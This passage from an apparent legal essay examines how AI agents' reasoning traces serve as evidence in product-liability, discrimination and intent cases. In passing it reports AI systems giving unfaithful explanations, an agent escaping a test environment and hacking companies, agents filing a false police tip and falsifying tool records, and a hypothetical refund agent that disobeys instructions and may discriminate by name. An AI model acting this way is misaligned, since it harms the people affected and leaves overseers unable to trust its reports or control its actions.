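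The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He does not have to prove why the agent sent the command. He cannot see the company's records, so Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once he has made a plausible case. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. According to Chambers' *Defective by Design*, the court also presumes this when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or when an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage. Under Article 10, if a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for claimants to prove a defect or a causal link, they can show that it is likely and the court will presume it. The company can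 rebut all these presumptions.

A company therefore has a strong incentive to hand over a reasoning trace, even an embarrassing one. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. If the model did not write out its reasoning, there is no trace to disclose. If the provider encrypted the reasoning, the shop may hold a copy that it cannot read, and it is unclear whether such a copy is at its disposal. The customer might then have to rely on the presumption for complex products.

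The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification may bring them under the new rules. A software update can count as a substantial modification.

### Blaming the agent

California now forbids the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a guardrail after cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

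The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". This rule does not make the shop liable for everything its agent does, since the customer still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The shop may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, about the fault of others.

These exceptions could make it unclear how a defendant may use a rationale. Suppose the trace shows that the agent ignored an instruction never to restart an overheating heater. The shop cannot use the trace to argue that the agent, rather than the shop, caused the fire. But it could use the trace to argue that nobody could have foreseen the disobedience, or that the model's provider was at fault.

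### When the law asks for the real reason

Some rules make liability depend on what a person knew or why they acted. In English law, a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knew that it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. A Just Security article on crimes involving generative AI explains that criminal liability generally requires a culpable mental state as well as a wrongful act. Judges in discrimination cases have also faced Davidson's problem of an action with two possible reasons.

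In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), Ann Hopkins sued an accounting firm that had put off her application to become a partner. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, but one also advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Four Supreme Court justices said that her sex was a motivating factor if the firm, answering truthfully at the moment of decision, would have given it as one of its reasons. A declared reason is supposed to be such an answer, but it may not be truthful.

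The Court allowed the firm to escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. In 1991 Congress changed this for Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work. An employer now breaks that law if sex or race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. Proving that it would have made the same decision only limits what the employee can recover.

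*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) applied a but-for test, which Justice Neil Gorsuch described as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after joining a gay softball league. Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has fired him because of his sex.

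An event can have several but-for causes. Gorsuch's example was a crash that happened because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by citing another necessary reason. However, the but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination. If the firm would have rejected Hopkins for her manner alone or for her sex alone, her sex was not a but-for cause, although it could still have been a motivating factor.

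### A refusal that may have turned on ethnicity

*Hopkins* and *Bostock* were about jobs. An American customer could sue the shop under Section 1981, a post-Civil War law against racial discrimination in contracts. The Supreme Court held in a 2020 case against Comcast that claims under this law require but-for causation. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers shops. British courts ask whether ethnicity had a significant influence on the decision, and the House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that a person can discriminate without being conscious of it.

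Suppose a polite customer asks for a refund on a product that is genuinely defective, and the agent refuses, recording "photographs do not clearly show defect". The customer suspects that the agent inferred his ethnicity from his name. The shop reruns the complaint 100 times with his name and 100 times with a name more common among the ethnic majority. The agent refuses 60 times with his name and 40 times with the other.

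A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the name probably influences the agent. It is harder to tell whether it made the difference for this customer, because the agent might have refused him anyway. At least 20 of the 60 refusals depended on the name, so the chance that any one of them did is at least

1 − (refusal rate with the other name / refusal rate with his name) = 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%

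The true figure could be higher, because his name may also have turned some refusals into approvals, which the totals would not show. But a civil court decides whether his name more likely than not caused the refusal. The reruns guarantee a chance above 50% only if his name more than doubles the refusal rate. For example, if the agent had refused 25 times with the other name, the minimum would be 58%. American courts sometimes use a similar doubling rule to decide whether a chemical caused a person's illness.

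The result of 60 against 40 is much better evidence that the name had a significant influence than that it was a but-for cause. The same experiment might therefore be enough to win the case in Britain but leave it undecided under Section 1981.

The shop might object that names also suggest age, class or region, so changing the name does not isolate ethnicity. Testing several names from each group would help. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor, makes the more basic objection that one cannot switch a person's race while leaving everything else about their social position unchanged. This is a serious problem for a general definition of discrimination, but the reruns would still show that the agent treats complaints differently when they differ only in the name.

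The log alone would prove much less. A reasoning trace that treats the customer's name as a sign of fraud is strong evidence against the shop, but a trace that doesn't mention the name is only weak evidence in the shop's favour, because models in the hint experiments often omitted cues that had changed their answers. The declared reason could be correct but incomplete, since unclear photographs and the name might both have contributed. The most useful records would be those needed to rerun the complaint.

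If the customer proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the shop loses under the Equality Act unless it proves that it did not discriminate. An unsupported log entry about photographs might not be enough to prove that.

Claims of indirect discrimination, which American law calls disparate impact, can succeed without proof of a discriminatory reason. The customer would have to show that one of the shop's practices put his ethnic group at a disadvantage, and the shop would have to justify the practice. To show the disadvantage, he would need a record of every decision, including refusals, and some way to identify customers' ethnic groups. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

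### Pretext

A false explanation can be evidence of a hidden reason. Since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), American courts have often examined workplace discrimination claims in three steps. The employee presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to show this reason is a pretext. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court said that a jury may treat dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt, and that the employer is in the best position to give its real reason.

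The same inference is weaker when an AI agent wrote the explanation, because models give false explanations even when there is nothing to hide. Claude, for example, incorrectly said that it had added two numbers by the schoolbook method. If reruns showed that the agent would have refused even with clear photographs, its stated reason would be misleading, but that would be only weak evidence that ethnicity was the real reason. The inference is stronger if the shop's managers repeat the agent's explanation in court after learning that it is false, because the managers are then being dishonest.

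In another dispute, people used a chatbot's rationales for their own decision. Justin Fox, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, asked ChatGPT for short verdicts on humanities grants that the government was considering cancelling. Techdirt quotes the results, which came out in depositions. The verdict against a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was that its focus on gender risked contributing to diversity programmes by "amplifying marginalized voices". Fox called the chatbot an "intermediary step", while Techdirt argues that he used it to justify what he had already decided.

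If Techdirt is right, the verdicts are weak evidence of why the government cancelled the grants, and a court should look for Fox's own reasons. If Fox used the verdicts to choose which grants to cancel, they helped cause the cancellations. The wording of the verdicts would be the same in both cases, so a court would need the prompts, emails and dates to tell which happened.

An organisation may also be liable when an unbiased person makes the final decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital fired Vincent Staub after complaints from supervisors hostile to his military service, though the manager who fired him did not share their hostility. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable, because the supervisors had meant to get him fired and their complaints had helped to cause it. A clerk who rejects refunds on the agent's recommendation is in a similar position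 to that manager. But the ruling depended on what the supervisors intended, and legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything.

### The dispute over artificial intent

Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that the usual legal tests fail when applied to opaque AI. Tests of intent depend on a person's aims, but a system that learns from data may adopt a strategy that nobody chose or could have predicted.

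American law, for example, makes spoofing a crime, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software whose orders would act as decoys. If a trading system had instead learned by itself that cancelled orders were profitable, nobody would have given that instruction, and prosecutors might have found nobody with the necessary intent.

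Bathaee thinks that tests of causation fail too, because they usually limit liability to consequences that someone could have foreseen. He proposes a sliding scale, where courts would apply the ordinary tests when people understand and supervise a system, and relax them when it is opaque or works autonomously.

Agents that write out their reasoning give courts evidence that Bathaee could not have considered in 2018, but an unreliable trace may not reveal an agent's aims. His claim about causation is weaker, because the shop could test the effect of a customer's name by rerunning the agent with a different name, without understanding the model's internal workings. Foreseeability is harder to establish, because reruns today do not show what the company could have predicted before it used the agent.

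In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) would have courts apply objective standards to AI, which don't require finding intentions inside software. The law already judges people by such standards when it asks whether they acted reasonably, or presumes that they intended the foreseeable results of their actions. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that design or use AI responsible. A company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

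For the heater, this is close to ordinary negligence. It would make more difference in the discrimination case, where the shop could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against an agent that reacts to names. Presuming intent would be more drastic, because it could turn any foreseeable disadvantage to an ethnic group into intentional discrimination. Foreseeability is not enough under American constitutional law. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a legislature discriminates intentionally only if it acts because of a measure's effect on a group, and not merely in spite of it.

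Other approaches keep intent but change where courts look for it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called "operational agency" for AI systems that act independently without being legal persons. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent, which tests whether guaranteeing an outcome changes what an agent does, could help specify what counts as intent under such a fiction.

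In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer had known. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price after a fault at an exchange, and the exchange argued that the seller had known the buyers were making a mistake. The court found that the programmer had not known of any mistake up to the time of the sales. Looking at his knowledge made sense because the program was deterministic and only carried out what he had written. The refund agent is different because no programmer wrote a rule that decides how it will respond to a particular name.

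O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not sacrifice scrutability for better capabilities. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, and another in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In many countries it is a crime to knowingly give the police false information. If no employee knows about a tip before an agent sends it, there may be nobody with the knowledge the crime requires.

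Both had already worked on a related proposal with two other legal scholars. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design agents that obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person. Checking whether an agent obeys a law against knowingly making false statements requires evidence of what it treated as true. A legible trace could provide this evidence, while a record of the message would show only that the tip was false.

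The argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability is therefore strongest for laws about intent and knowledge. It is weaker for negligence, because using an agent that nobody can monitor may itself be careless. Where liability depends on proving knowledge, developers may benefit from models that leave no incriminating reasoning. The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour would remove much of this benefit, but they would not restore the missing evidence.

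### Getting a rationale into evidence

A rationale can help in court only if it still exists. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Parties in federal civil cases must preserve electronic records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. But a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deleted its traces after 30 days, before anyone complained, would probably avoid that instruction.

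Whoever offers the log must also authenticate it, or show that it is what they claim. In American federal courts, they need only enough evidence for a jury to reach that conclusion. They can describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results, under Rule 901(b)(9), or submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead, under Rule 902(13).

Authenticating a rationale does not show that it is true. A certificate could establish that the agent wrote "photographs do not clearly show defect" at 14:02, but not that it refused for that reason. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal court opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses a memo that considered whether the rule confuses authentication with reliability and warned that abolishing it could cause problems for simpler machine evidence. Authentication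 itself is harder if an agent could have falsified its tool records, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it was true. The American rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so the hearsay rule usually doesn't cover machine output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, adds that the hearsay rule is poorly suited to machine output because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

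*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a different view, held by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

If courts did this, the log's admissibility would depend partly on who offered it. A customer could probably use it against the shop, much as a party can use some statements by an opponent's employees. The shop would probably have to rely on the exception for business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply that exception to a train driver's account of a crash, because the railway's business was running trains and the report was mainly useful for litigation. A declared reason recorded with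 every refund would therefore be more likely to qualify than an explanation the shop requested after hearing from the customer's lawyer. The hearsay rule would not exclude the log if the customer offered it only to show that the shop had received a warning. In English civil cases, hearsay is admissible and the judge decides how much weight it deserves.

The Advisory Committee has also been considering a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. The version published in August 2025 would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence. Many commenters found that term too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. The committee's revised draft covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional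 cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under a draft note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment yet. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

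Even if the rule took effect, it might not cover most rationales. It would apply to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match. A rationale such as "I refused because the photographs were unclear" is more like an ordinary witness's account of a decision. An expert witness would probably have to present the rerun results, and the expert's methods would have to satisfy the existing Rule 702.

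No reported court decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended on an agent's reasoning trace. One witness said in testimony on Rule 707, published by U.S. Courts (2026), that they had found no case up to January 2026 of anyone trying to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and others told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Courts have therefore given little guidance on how to weigh a rationale, but existing legal tests indicate what a party would need from the log.

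| Legal element | Whose reasons count | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct caused the harm | Nobody's | What the agent did and when, with enough detail to work out what would have happened otherwise |
| Negligence | Nobody's, although what the company knew or should have known matters | Warnings, instructions, tests and earlier failures |
| Product defect | Nobody's | How the product behaved, which version was running and whether it malfunctioned |
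| Intent or knowledge | Usually a person's; an agent's legal status is disputed | What people knew, wanted and told the agent to do, and any evidence of what the agent treated as true |
| But-for discrimination | The decision-maker's; unsettled for an agent | Inputs, model version and settings that allow a rerun with only the protected characteristic changed |
| Motivating factor or significant influence | The decision-maker's; unsettled for an agent | Evidence that the characteristic contributed, even if the agent might have refused anyway |
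| Pretext | Those of the organisation that gives the explanation | The reason recorded at the time, similar cases, and what staff knew when they repeated it |
| Indirect discrimination | Nobody's, but the organisation must justify the practice | All decisions, including refusals, with some way to compare groups |
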